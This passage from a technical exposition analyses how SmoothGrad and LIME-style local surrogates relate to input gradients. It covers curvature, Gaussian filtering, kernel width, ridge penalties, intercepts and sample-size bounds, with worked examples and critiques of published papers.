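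$$\text{curvature} = -8\sin(4x_1), \qquad \text{gap} = -2\cos(4x_1)\left(1 - e^{-8\sigma^2}\right)$$

The gap is largest at x₁ = 0, where the curvature is zero, and vanishes at x₁ = π/8, where the curvature reaches its maximum size of 8. An analyst who expected more disagreement where the Hessian is larger would therefore rank the inputs in reverse order.

The gap depends on how the curvature changes around x, and some of those changes cancel as well. For f(t) = t⁴ at t = 0, the curvature rises equally on both sides, so the slopes on the left still offset the slopes on the right. Only the antisymmetric part of the model around x, the part that changes sign when ε does, contributes to the expected explanation. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) derive this property in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* and regard it as a defect, because they expect an attribution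 to reflect the feature's total contribution to the prediction. For estimating the gradient, it is an advantage, because the symmetric part has zero slope at x.

Curvature matters in other ways. It sets the constant L in the worst-case bound. If the samples are centered at x + δ instead of x, a quadratic model has a gap of Hδ. With finitely many samples, the terms Hε don't cancel completely, which adds random error. One-sided changes don't cancel either. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026), which explains language models by masking words, finds that when the effect of masking is predicted from gradients alone, the error grows with the square of the change.

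Methods that differ in more than scale can also disagree on quadratic models. *GRANITE* (2026) uses the function 3x₁x₂ + x₃ + 2x₄ to illustrate how feature-based explanations conflict because they treat interactions and dependence between features differently. With the same centered Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and C-LIME would both return the gradient, (3x₂, 3x₁, 1, 2), at every scale, so the width of a centered Gaussian cannot cause a conflict over this function.

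### Gaussian noise as a filter

The exponential factors in the running example are instances of a general rule. For a wave sin(ωᵀx), where the vector ω holds its frequency along each feature, averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the gradient by

$$e^{-\sigma^2 \|\omega\|^2 / 2}$$

Feature 1 enters with frequency 4, which gives a factor of exp(−8σ²), and feature 2 with frequency 1, which gives exp(−σ²/2). If we can write the model as a sum of waves, the averaged gradient is the sum of their gradients, each multiplied by its own factor. The noise therefore acts as a low-pass filter that leaves slow variation almost unchanged and removes fast variation. The factor falls to one half at a frequency of about 1.18/σ, or a wavelength of about 5.3σ. The wave in feature 1 has a wavelength of 1.57, so its slope is reduced to 73% of its original value at σ = 0.2 and to 14% at σ = 0.5.

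Differentiation has the opposite effect, because it multiplies a wave's amplitude by its frequency. This is why feature 1 has the larger gradient in the running example despite its smaller amplitude. Combining the two effects, Mehrpanah and colleagues describe a perturbed gradient as a band-pass filter, which gives the most weight to a middle range of frequencies. For averaged gradients with Gaussian noise, the combined factor is ‖ω‖ exp(−σ²‖ω‖²/2), which peaks at a frequency of 1/σ. A smaller σ therefore moves the peak to a higher frequency.

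They apply the same reading to a variant that averages squared gradients, but it doesn't carry over. For a single wave sin(ωt) at t = 0, the average squared gradient is

$$\frac{\omega^2}{2} \left( 1 + e^{-2\sigma^2\omega^2} \right)$$

This never falls below half its value at σ = 0, however high the frequency, because squaring removes the signs that allow fast oscillations to cancel. The smoothing gap derived here therefore does not apply to squared SmoothGrad maps.

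### Whether SmoothGrad smooths the gradient

Interpreting SmoothGrad as a filter conflicts with an earlier claim. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, continued the Taylor expansion beyond the σ² term. They found that SmoothGrad is approximately the plain gradient plus a series of its even-order derivatives, multiplied by powers of σ. They saw no smoothing term in this series, so they concluded that SmoothGrad does not make the gradient smooth.

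The series is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. In the notation used here, the series is

$$\nabla f + \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \Delta \nabla f + \frac{1}{2!} \left( \frac{\sigma^2}{2} \right)^2 \Delta^2 \nabla f + \dots$$

For feature 1 of the running example this becomes

$$2 \left( 1 - 8\sigma^2 + 32\sigma^4 - \dots \right) = 2 e^{-8\sigma^2}$$

which is the low-pass factor times the gradient. The smoothing is the sum of the whole series, so no single term could represent it. The definition of SmoothGrad leads to the same answer without any series. The average is

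$$\mathbb{E}[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)] = \int \nabla f(x+t)\, \varphi_\sigma(t)\, dt$$

where φ_σ is the density of the noise. This integral is the convolution of the gradient with a Gaussian, which is what smoothing means in signal processing.

As x₁ varies, the gradient for feature 1 ranges from −2 to 2, but the averaged gradient at σ = 0.5 ranges only from −0.27 to 0.27. More generally, if a one-dimensional gradient is at most G in absolute value, its average changes by at most 0.80G/σ per unit of distance, even if the gradient has jumps.

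Seo and colleagues were right that SmoothGrad contains information about higher derivatives that the plain gradient lacks. But their series is a poor way to calculate SmoothGrad, and they considered direct computation intractable themselves. At σ = 0.5, the partial sums for feature 1 are 2, −2, 2, −0.67, 0.67 and 0.13 before settling toward 0.27. Even for a single tanh unit, the full series diverges at every positive σ because the derivatives grow too quickly. The first correction is still accurate when σ is small, and averaging sampled gradients works at any σ.

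### Measurements on image networks

Networks with ReLU units contain much more high-frequency variation than smooth ones. A ReLU unit returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1. The Fourier transform of this kink decays only as 1/ω², and differentiation slows the decay to 1/ω. A given amount of noise therefore removes more variation from a ReLU network than from a smooth one.

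Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tested this on images in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*. They define an "explanation gap" as the squared distance between a model's gradient and that of the smoothed version an explanation method implicitly uses, summed over the training data. For SmoothGrad, each term in this sum is the squared length of the smoothing gap. They measured the explanation gap only by proxy, computing the average spatial frequency of each explanation map, which is high when neighboring pixels have very different attributions, and recording how much each method changed it.

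The table gives averages over 1,000 images, in the paper's scaled units. All but the last two rows are for convolutional networks trained on Imagenette, a small image dataset, with either ReLU or a smoothed version of it. The last two rows are for pretrained networks tested on ImageNet.

| Network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ReLU | 0.390 | 0.286 | 0.104 |
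| Convolutional, smoothed ReLU | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.263 | 0.247 | 0.017 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B16) | 0.222 | 0.221 | 0.001 |

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation reduced the change about twentyfold, which is the direction the filter predicts. But when Mehrpanah and colleagues compared transformers with different activations, they found that the architecture did more than the activation to keep the changes small.

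These numbers can't substitute for measuring the smoothing gap itself. Spatial frequency describes variation from one pixel to the next within a map, whereas the filter factor concerns how the output varies as pixel values change. The paper links the two only for the highest frequencies in images, under assumptions about how networks behave during training. The paper also converts attributions to ranks before measuring them. If smoothing halved every entry of the gradient, the ranks and the proxy would stay the same, but the gap would be half the length of the original gradient.

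Other recent work addresses either disagreement between explanations or curvature, but not the relationship between the two. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite an earlier comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Those methods differ in much more than their perturbation scale, so we can infer little about the smoothing gap from that figure. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) connects curvature with how easily a small, deliberate change to the input can alter a gradient explanation. Curvature is the right quantity there because an adversary moves the input in one chosen direction, so effects from different directions can't cancel.

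A direct test would compute C-LIME and the input gradient for the same inputs at several small values of σ, then check how well the size of the Hessian and σ²/2 times the gradient of the Laplacian each predict the distance between the two explanations. For smooth models, the Laplacian term should predict the distance much better. The two predictors would differ most clearly on inputs where the Hessian is large but nearly constant.

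## Setting the kernel width, the penalty and the intercept

C-LIME approaches the input gradient because its samples concentrate around x as σ shrinks. Most surrogate software draws its samples from one wide distribution and relies on the kernel width ν to make the fit local. It usually also adds a ridge penalty, and some formulas and proofs omit the intercept. With unlimited samples, an intercept and no penalty, the surrogate's coefficients still approach the gradient as ν shrinks. With a fixed ridge penalty they approach zero, and without an intercept they approach a vector that depends on the size of the prediction.

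### Where the weighted samples are centered

Suppose a surrogate on continuous features draws each sample a from N(m, s²I) and gives it the weight

$$\pi(a) = \exp\left( -\frac{\|a - x\|^2}{2\nu^2} \right)$$

The 2 in the denominator makes ν the standard deviation of the kernel. Ribeiro and colleagues omit the 2, so a width of ν in their formula corresponds to ν/√2 here.

Weighting a sample has the same effect on the expected fit as drawing it more or less often. We can therefore multiply the sampling density by the weight, rescale the product so that it integrates to 1, and treat the result as the distribution of an unweighted fit. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the product is

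$$-\frac{\|a - m\|^2}{2s^2} - \frac{\|a - x\|^2}{2\nu^2}$$

This is quadratic in a, so the new distribution is also Gaussian. Completing the square gives its center c and its variance τ² in each feature:

$$c = \frac{\nu^2 m + s^2 x}{\nu^2 + s^2}, \qquad \tau^2 = \frac{\nu^2 s^2}{\nu^2 + s^2}$$

By the equality theorem for matched Gaussian noise, the surrogate's expected slopes equal SmoothGrad's output at c with noise of standard deviation τ. As ν goes to zero, c tends to x and τ tends to zero, so the expected slopes tend to the gradient at x.

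At a finite width, the center lies between the input and the sampling mean. For x = 1, m = 0, s = 1 and ν = 0.5, the center is 0.8 and the variance is 0.2. If the model is f(t) = t², the gradient at x is 2, but the surrogate's slope is 1.6, which is the gradient at 0.8. The difference comes from the off-center sampling. If the samples were symmetric around x, the slope would be 2 at any scale, because the effects of the constant curvature on either side of x would cancel.

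The table applies the formula to the running example, now explained at x = (1, 1) using samples drawn around the origin with s = 1.

| Kernel width ν | Center of the weighted samples | Standard deviation τ | Expected slopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (0.80, 0.80) | 0.45 | (−0.40, 0.95) |
| 0.2 | (0.96, 0.96) | 0.20 | (−1.12, 0.84) |
| 0.1 | (0.99, 0.99) | 0.10 | (−1.26, 0.82) |
| Limit | (1, 1) | 0 | (−1.31, 0.81) |

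At ν = 0.5 the surrogate ranks feature 2 first, although feature 1 has the larger gradient. SmoothGrad at x with σ = 0.5 would return (−0.18, 0.72). To match the surrogate, SmoothGrad has to use τ in place of σ and c in place of x.

For small widths, we can expand the averaged gradient around x. The center is off by about ν²(m − x)/s² and the variance is about ν², which gives

$$w \approx \nabla f(x) + \nu^2 \left[ \frac{H(x)\,(m - x)}{s^2} + \frac{1}{2} \nabla(\Delta f)(x) \right]$$

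The first term in the brackets is the gap added by sampling off-center, and it depends on the Hessian itself. The second is the smoothing gap of a centered surrogate. Both shrink in proportion to ν².

### The same bias in local linear regression

Statisticians know the weighted fit as local linear regression, a method for estimating a curve from scattered data. Its bias has the same two parts for any smooth sampling density p, as a short derivation in one dimension shows. Near x, the density is approximately

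$$p(x+t) \approx p(x)\, e^{kt}, \qquad k = \frac{p'(x)}{p(x)}$$

Multiplying a Gaussian kernel by e^{kt} moves its center by ν²k and leaves its width unchanged. The slope is therefore an average of f′ around x + ν²k, and its bias is approximately

$$\nu^2 \left[ f''(x)\, \frac{p'(x)}{p(x)} + \frac{1}{2} f'''(x) \right]$$

For a Gaussian sampler, p′/p equals (m − x)/s², which gives the earlier expression. The formula also applies to a surrogate fitted to the model's outputs on real data points, where p is the density of the data. The surrogate's slope then approximates the model's gradient at a point slightly toward the denser side of x.

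Uneven sampling has little effect on the fitted value at x. The bias of that value is about ν²f″(x)/2, with no term for the density, because the fitted line corrects for the shift in the center. Most users of local linear regression want this value, but an explanation uses the slope, which uneven sampling still affects.

### LIME's default width

Published accounts of LIME's default width differ. For tabular data, *S-LIME* (Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues, 2022) gives 0.75, while LIME's documentation (*lime package*) gives 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns, which is 2.37 for ten features. For images, the documentation and Tan and colleagues both give 0.25. The code also takes the square root of the exponential in the published formula. This puts the 2 back into the denominator, so the width in the software is ν as defined in this section.

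By default, the tabular version standardizes the features and draws its samples around the training mean, which corresponds to m = 0 and s = 1. The option `sample_around_instance` centers them on x instead. With discretization off, ten features and the default width, the formula for c then gives

$$c = \frac{x}{1 + 5.625} \approx 0.15\,x$$

The center of the weighted samples lies 85% of the way from the input to the training mean, and τ is 0.92, nearly as wide as the data. The explanation therefore describes the model around an average input much more than around x. Adding columns makes this worse because the default width grows with their number. A comparison with a gradient should at least use `sample_around_instance`, which removes the shift at every width.

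### The number of samples that still count

The obvious remedy is a smaller width, but most of the samples then receive almost no weight. A standard measure of how many still count is the effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left( \sum_i \pi_i \right)^2}{\sum_i \pi_i^2}$$

It equals n when all weights are the same and 1 when a single sample carries all the weight. For large n, dividing it by n gives the effective share (E[π])²/E[π²]. When x = m, we can calculate both expectations one feature at a time:

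$$\mathbb{E}[\pi] = \left( \frac{\nu^2}{\nu^2 + s^2} \right)^{d/2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\pi^2] = \left( \frac{\nu^2}{\nu^2 + 2s^2} \right)^{d/2}$$

The effective share is therefore

$$\left[ \frac{\nu^2\,(\nu^2 + 2s^2)}{(\nu^2 + s^2)^2} \right]^{d/2}$$

Because the exponent is d/2, the fraction of samples that remain falls exponentially as the number of features d grows. With s = 1 and ν = 0.5, the bracket is 0.36, so 60% of the samples remain with one feature but only 0.6% with ten. That is about 30 of the 5,000 samples LIME draws by default for tabular data, which is very few for fitting the eleven coefficients of a linear model with ten features.

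An input away from the sampling mean does worse. The share then has an additional factor:

$$\exp\left( -\frac{s^2\, \|x - m\|^2}{(\nu^2 + s^2)(\nu^2 + 2s^2)} \right)$$

The last column of the table uses an input one standard deviation from the mean in every feature, which is about as far away as a typical data point.

| Kernel width ν | Shift of the center toward the mean | Effective samples, x at the mean | Effective samples, typical x |
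|---|---|---|---|
| 2.37 (default) | 85% | 4,456 | 3,655 |
| 1 | 50% | 1,187 | 224 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 30 | below 1 |
| 0.2 | 4% | below 1 | below 1 |
| 0.1 | 1% | below 1 | below 1 |

*Ten features, s = 1, 5,000 samples drawn around the training mean.*

A real run can't have fewer than one effective sample, so a calculated value below 1 means that the few samples closest to x carry nearly all the weight, and the result depends on where they fell. At ν = 0.1, 30 effective samples would take about ten billion queries even for an input at the mean. No row of the table gives a typical input both a well-centered neighborhood and enough samples. The advice in *Green LIME* to use a small width for highly non-linear models should therefore include narrowing the sampling as well.

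Sampling directly from the narrow distribution avoids the waste. The chapter *LIME and Neighborhood* mentions this as an alternative to LIME's procedure, which samples first and weights afterwards. C-LIME samples this way, drawing from N(x, τ²I) with equal weights. This keeps the same width as before, puts the center exactly on x, and lets all 5,000 samples contribute equally to the fit.

### A fixed ridge penalty sends the slopes to zero

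In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues work out what LIME's default ridge penalty would do to C-LIME. Their Lemma 6 adds λ‖w‖² to the expected squared error and leaves the intercept unpenalized. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero, as in the proof without a penalty, now gives

$$(\Sigma + \lambda I)\, w = \mathrm{cov}(a, f(a))$$

With Σ = σ²I, the covariance equals σ² times the averaged gradient, so

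$$w = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2 + \lambda}\; \mathrm{SG}_\sigma(x)$$

For λ = 1, the factor is 0.5 at σ = 1 and about 0.01 at σ = 0.1. As σ goes to zero with λ fixed, the averaged gradient approaches the input gradient, but the factor goes to zero, so the fitted slopes do too. Small perturbations barely change the output, so a linear fit can reduce the squared error only by an amount proportional to σ², while the penalty for any given slopes stays the same.

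If every feature has the same noise, the penalty shrinks all slopes by the same factor, so their ranking, signs and cosine similarity with the gradient don't change. A rank-based comparison wouldn't detect the shrinkage, but a distance-based one would show a large disagreement at small σ, where the theory predicts agreement.

Unequal noise can also change the ranking of features. Suppose a linear model has slopes 1 and 10, and the perturbations have standard deviations 1 and 0.1. With λ = 1, the first slope becomes 0.5 and the second about 0.1. The penalty reverses their order, even though an unpenalized surrogate would recover both slopes exactly.

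The simplest correction is to set λ to zero. If the fit needs a penalty for numerical stability, λ should shrink faster than σ². The user can also regress the output on the scaled perturbations (a − x)/σ and divide the resulting slopes by σ. The penalty then multiplies every slope by 1/(1 + λ) regardless of σ, and the user can undo this by multiplying the slopes by 1 + λ.

### How small weights strengthen the penalty

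LIME's penalty is weaker than a penalty of λ = 1. Tan and colleagues point out that the original implementation uses λ = α/n, with α constant, in a formula that averages the squared errors over n samples. Their default α is 1, so with 5,000 equally weighted samples λ is only 0.0002, which is harmless at moderate scales.

The kernel weights undo much of this. Let P be the sampling distribution, P̃ the reweighted one, and Z = E[π] the average weight under P. Since averaging π times the error under P is the same as averaging the error under P̃ and multiplying by Z, the objective is

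$$Z\; \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{P}}\left[ (f - g)^2 \right] + \lambda \|w\|^2$$

Dividing the objective by Z doesn't move the minimum, but it turns the penalty into λ/Z. When the weights are small, Z is small too, so the same λ penalizes much more strongly. λ/Z is the rescaled penalty in GLIME, Tan and colleagues' generalization of LIME, although their printed definition of Z includes an extra factor P that the derivation doesn't support.

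For Gaussian samples, Z is the E[π] calculated above. Combining it with Lemma 6 gives the expected slopes of a weighted, penalized surrogate:

$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \lambda/Z}\; \mathbb{E}\left[ \nabla f(c + \tau u) \right], \qquad u \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I)$$

With ten features, x at the sampling mean, s = 1 and λ = 1/5,000, the factor in front is 0.99 at ν = 1, 0.24 at ν = 0.5 and about 0.00002 at ν = 0.2. These values describe the penalty's effect on the expected fit, and the small effective sample also adds random error.

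The order of the limits therefore matters. If n grows at a fixed width, λ = α/n vanishes and the slopes tend to the averaged gradient, which then tends to the input gradient as the width shrinks. If the width shrinks at a fixed n, the slopes go to zero. At ν = 0.1 in the same example, a user would need about 10¹⁴ samples to bring the factor up to 0.99.

### Unstable and empty explanations

Tan and colleagues sought to explain in 2023 why LIME gives different answers with different random seeds. They worked with images, where LIME hides random patches and the distance from the original depends on how many are hidden. With 20 patches and a width of 0.25, a sample with half the patches hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰, and a sample with one hidden has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. Only about 2 in 100,000 samples hide one patch or none. With such small weights, the penalty dominates the objective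 and pushes the slopes toward zero, so small random differences determine which patches rank highest.

In their main experiment, Tan and colleagues used the image classifier ResNet18 on 100 ImageNet images and explained each prediction with ten random seeds. They compared the 20 highest-ranked patches from each pair of runs using the Jaccard index, the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either. At a width of 0.25, LIME's index was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. Two versions of GLIME gave stable explanations with 200 to 400 samples. One of them, GLIME-Binomial, draws from the reweighted distribution P̃ and has the same limit as LIME, so the improvement came from the sampling, not from a change in what the method estimates.

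They also removed the penalty and the weights separately. Removing the penalty made LIME only slightly more stable, while removing the weights made it more stable at small widths. This fits the two effects derived above. The average size of the weights determines how strongly the penalty shrinks the slopes, and setting λ to zero removes this shrinkage. But it doesn't change how many samples count, which depends on how uneven the weights are. Removing the weights also widens the neighborhood, so the more stable explanation describes a different region.

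These results have two limitations. Tan and colleagues used Euclidean distance, following the original paper's recommendation for images, but the software's documentation lists cosine distance as the default. Under cosine distance, a sample with half its patches hidden is 0.29 from the original, and its weight at a width of 0.25 is about 0.5. We therefore expect much less of this instability with the default settings. The claim that GLIME converges "exponentially faster" also rests partly on comparing upper bounds on the number of samples needed. LIME's bound contains the factor 2⁸ᵈ and GLIME-Binomial's doesn't, but upper bounds can be loose, so the experiment is better evidence.

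A year earlier, Gaudel and colleagues had trained a random forest on the UCI wine dataset and used LIME, with discretization turned off, to explain the same wine at kernel widths of 0.1, 0.75 and 100. At 0.1, every coefficient was zero. Between 0.75 and 100, the ranking of the features changed. They found that at 0.1 nearly all of the sample weight fell on the wine being explained, which LIME includes among its samples. They concluded that this left a trivial training set, and that one has to choose the width and the samples together.

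The two papers describe the same process but emphasize different steps. Gaudel and colleagues don't mention the ridge penalty or include it in their formula for LIME. But concentrated weights alone don't produce zero slopes. Least squares without a penalty gives the same slopes if we multiply all weights by 10⁻¹⁰. When one sample has nearly all the weight, the fit passes through that sample, and the next closest samples determine the slopes, however small their weights. The slopes would be erratic, but they would be zero only if the model's outputs at these samples were equal or rounding erased the remaining weights.

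The penalty explains the zero coefficients. Because the wine data has 13 features, the 5,000 random samples would have a combined expected weight of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ at a width of 0.1, even for a wine exactly at the training mean. With a penalty of α = 1, samples with so little weight could not produce a visible slope for any ordinary model, including a linear one. If Gaudel and colleagues kept LIME's default regression, Tan and colleagues' diagnosis explains the null coefficients, and Gaudel and colleagues' own diagnosis explains the lack of information behind them.

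The wine example leaves some doubt because its model is a random forest, which is piecewise constant and so has zero gradient almost everywhere. Gaudel and colleagues note that a sufficiently local surrogate of such a model should have zero slopes, so LIME may have returned the correct gradient for the wrong reason. Repeating the test with and without the penalty on a logistic regression, whose gradient is known and nonzero, would settle the question.

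The ranking may have changed between kernel widths of 0.75 and 100 simply because the two LIME explanations describe different regions. This would happen if LIME sampled around the training mean, as it does by default. The center of the weighted samples would then be 36% of the way from the wine to the mean at the smaller width and almost all of the way at the larger one. The smaller width would also leave only about 6 effective samples for a typical wine, so some of the change may be random.

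Both papers propose drawing samples at the intended scale and weighting them equally. For tabular data, S-LIME draws from a Gaussian around x and limits the number of features in the explanation. Without that limit, S-LIME is the same as C-LIME, and Gaudel and colleagues state that C-LIME's slopes tend to the gradient of a differentiable model. GLIME's Gaussian version keeps LIME's other components, including the penalty. Equal weights make Z equal to 1, but the factor σ²/(σ² + λ) from Lemma 6 remains, so at a fixed number of samples GLIME's slopes still go to zero as σ does.

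### Leaving out the intercept

The results so far assume that the surrogate has an intercept. Suppose instead that someone fits f(a) ≈ wᵀa to the raw perturbed inputs a = x + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, σ²I) and no intercept. Setting the derivative of the expected squared error to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}[a a^\top]\, w = \mathbb{E}[a f(a)]$$

The matrix on the left is xxᵀ + σ²I. By Stein's lemma, the right-hand side equals x E[f(a)] + σ²g, where g is the averaged gradient. In any direction perpendicular to x, the terms containing x vanish and the slope equals that of g. Along x, the slope is

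$$\frac{\|x\|\, \mathbb{E}[f(a)] + \sigma^2 g_x}{\|x\|^2 + \sigma^2}$$

where gₓ is the component of g along x. As σ goes to zero, this tends to f(x)/‖x‖, which is the slope of a straight line from the origin to the model's output at x. Without an intercept, the fitted function has to be zero at the origin, and it has to pass close to f(x) because all the samples are there. These two requirements fix the slope along x before the local behavior of the model has any influence.

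The full limit is

$$\nabla f(x) + \frac{f(x) - x^\top \nabla f(x)}{\|x\|^2}\; x$$

The linear model f(a) = 10 + 2a₁ − a₂ has gradient (2, −1) everywhere, but at x = (1, 1) the fit without an intercept tends to (7, 4), which gives feature 2 the wrong sign. If the constant were 0 instead of 10, the result would be correct. Adding a constant to the model's output should not change the explanation, so doing this is a quick way to test an unfamiliar implementation.

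The error disappears whenever f(x) = xᵀ∇f(x). This holds for linear models without a constant, and for ReLU networks without bias terms wherever the gradient exists. A test on such a model would not reveal the missing intercept.

The mistake can occur in proofs too. Agarwal and colleagues include the intercept when they derive C-LIME's expected slopes, and note that it can be ignored after centering. But their Theorem 3, which bounds the number of samples C-LIME needs, starts from the formula E[aaᵀ]⁻¹E[a f(a)] with uncentered inputs. That formula gives the fit without an intercept, so the proof is about a different estimator. The bound also depends on ‖x‖, although shifting the features doesn't change C-LIME's slopes when it fits an intercept.

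If the samples are centered on x, regressing on a − x instead of a makes the intercept unnecessary in expectation. GLIME's Gaussian version works this way. In a finite sample, the perturbations don't average exactly to zero, so without an intercept the slopes absorb part of the constant f(x). This adds an error of about f(x)/(σ√n) to each slope, or about 3 when f(x) = 10, σ = 0.1 and n = 1,000. Including an intercept or subtracting f(x) from the outputs avoids this error.

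Off-center sampling with kernel weights makes the omission worse. The weighted perturbations then have mean c − x, and dividing this by their variance τ² gives (m − x)/s², whatever the width. As ν goes to zero, the slopes without an intercept tend to

$$\nabla f(x) + f(x)\, \frac{m - x}{s^2}$$

For f(t) = t² with x = 1, m = 0 and s = 1, the limit is 1, although the gradient is 2. Reducing the width or adding samples would not correct this. LIME's software fits an intercept and returns it with the slopes, so the problem mainly affects people who write their own surrogate from a published formula that omits the intercept, such as the one Tan and colleagues give for LIME.

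## Choosing the number of samples

When SmoothGrad and C-LIME weight all their samples around x equally, kernel weighting doesn't reduce the effective number of samples, and repeated runs differ only by random error. The standard error of a slope is its standard deviation across these runs. For a smooth model, both methods' standard errors fall as σ shrinks, but the published bound for C-LIME requires more samples at small σ.

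### The published bounds

Agarwal and colleagues give one bound for each method. For SmoothGrad, let G be the greatest length that the model's gradient reaches anywhere. Proposition 1 guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, an explanation within a distance ρ of the expected one if

$$n \ge C \left( \frac{G}{\rho} \right)^2 \ln\frac{d}{\delta}$$

The bound shows how n scales but doesn't give a value for n, because the constant C is unspecified. Halving ρ takes four times as many samples, as it does for any average. The number of features d and the failure probability δ affect n only logarithmically, so with ten features, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% less than doubles n. The scale σ doesn't appear because the proof uses only the gradient's maximum length, so the bound must also hold for gradients that change between their extremes over arbitrarily short distances.

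Theorem 3 covers C-LIME for models whose output lies between −1 and 1:

$$n \ge \frac{C\, d\, \ln(d/\delta)}{\min\left( \rho\sigma^2,\; \rho\sigma^3/\|x\|,\; \|x\|,\; 1/\sigma^2 \right)^2}$$

The first entry in the minimum arises because C-LIME divides a covariance by σ², which magnifies any error in that covariance. The next two entries contain the length of x because the proof omits the intercept that C-LIME fits, so the bound becomes infinite at x = 0. If the features are standardized, x = 0 is the average input, and C-LIME works normally there.

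The last entry, printed as 1/σ², appears to be a misprint for σ², because the proof requires n to be at least C ln(d/δ)/σ⁴. Agarwal and colleagues say that n should grow when σ is large as well as when it is small, but the growth at large σ comes only from the printed entry.

At small σ, the second entry dominates and n grows as 1/σ⁶. For 15 standardized features and a typical input with ‖x‖ = √15, with ρ = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, the theorem requires about 128,000 samples at σ = 1 and 128 billion at σ = 0.1.

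### The 2021 experiments

The experiments by Agarwal and colleagues needed far fewer perturbations. They used three classification datasets: 1,000 simulated points in two clusters, financial records of 10,503 Polish companies with 15 features, and 12,330 online shopping sessions with 11 features. For each dataset, they trained a network with two hidden layers of ten ELU units (ELU is a smoother relative of ReLU). They then computed both explanations for every test input and averaged the L1 distance between them (the sum of the absolute differences across features). This average came close to zero at about 100 perturbations with σ = 1.

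A second test compared each explanation with those of ten nearby inputs and recorded the largest distance. SmoothGrad's distances leveled off at about 200 perturbations, sooner than C-LIME's and closer to zero. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that SmoothGrad is more robust at a fixed number of perturbations. The two methods have the same expected explanation, so they are equally robust with unlimited samples. The difference must therefore come from random error, so the test is also evidence that C-LIME's explanations are noisier.

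The theorem also conflicts with the results on the bankruptcy data. It requires a million times more samples at σ² = 0.01 than at σ² = 1, but the explanations agreed faster at small σ. Agarwal and colleagues suspected that the conflict came from their worst-case analysis, in particular the bound on the inverse of the sample covariance matrix. Calculating the standard errors directly for a smooth model confirms this.

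### Standard errors for a smooth model

Near x, a smooth model is approximately quadratic:

$$f(x+\varepsilon) \approx f(x) + \nabla f(x)^\top \varepsilon + \frac{1}{2}\, \varepsilon^\top H \varepsilon$$

Each gradient that SmoothGrad samples is then ∇f(x) + Hε. Entry j of Hε has variance σ²(H²)ⱼⱼ, where (H²)ⱼⱼ is the sum of the squared entries in row j of the Hessian. Averaging n independent gradients divides this by n:

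$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{SG}_j) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\, (H^2)_{jj}$$

C-LIME fits the constant and linear terms exactly, whichever samples it draws. Its random error comes from the part that a linear model can't fit, the residual

$$r = \frac{1}{2} \left( \varepsilon^\top H \varepsilon - \sigma^2\, \mathrm{tr}\, H \right)$$

In large samples, the error in slope j is the average of εⱼr divided by σ², so its variance is E[εⱼ²r²]/(nσ⁴). To calculate the expectation, write ε = σu and r = σ²q, where u is a standard Gaussian vector. Then E[εⱼ²r²] = σ⁶E[uⱼ²q²]. Applying Stein's lemma twice gives

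$$\mathbb{E}[u_j^2 q^2] = \mathbb{E}[q^2] + \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial^2 (q^2)}{\partial u_j^2} \right]$$

The first term is the variance of a quadratic form in Gaussian variables, ‖H‖²/2, where ‖H‖² is the sum of all squared entries of H. The second derivative of q² is 2(Hu)ⱼ² + 2qHⱼⱼ, whose average is 2(H²)ⱼⱼ because q averages to zero. Therefore

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{C-LIME}_j) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{n} \left( \frac{\|H\|^2}{2} + 2\,(H^2)_{jj} \right)$$

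Both variances shrink in proportion to σ² because a smooth model is closer to linear over a smaller region. Dividing by σ² does not prevent this, since the residual also shrinks in proportion to σ².

C-LIME's variance is always at least 2.5 times SmoothGrad's, because ‖H‖² is at least (H²)ⱼⱼ. With H = I, ten features, σ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the standard error is 0.0032 for SmoothGrad and 0.0084 for C-LIME. C-LIME would need seven times as many samples to match SmoothGrad in this case, and 52 times as many with 100 features.

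The term ‖H‖²/2 is the same for every feature, so curvature in one feature adds noise to the estimated slopes of all the others. In the running example at x = (π/8, 0), the Hessian's only nonzero entry is −8, for feature 1. With σ = 0.1 and n = 1,000, the formulas give feature 2 a standard error of zero under SmoothGrad but 0.018 under C-LIME.

A gradient takes more computation than a query, which offsets part of SmoothGrad's advantage. Nesterov (2011) notes in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* that automatic differentiation computes a whole gradient with at most about four times the computation needed for the output. At that ratio, C-LIME takes less computation for a single feature, and SmoothGrad takes less for ten features with H = I. C-LIME also needs at least d + 1 samples to determine its coefficients. For a color image of 224 × 224 pixels, that means more than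 150,000 queries, whereas SmoothGrad users often stop at 50 gradients.

The theorem is still right that some models need more samples at small σ. If a bounded model jumps at x, the residual doesn't shrink with σ, and the standard error is of order 1/(σ√n). To keep the standard error constant, n must grow as 1/σ², much more slowly than 1/σ⁶. The ELU networks in the experiments have no such jumps.

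### Estimating the error from one run

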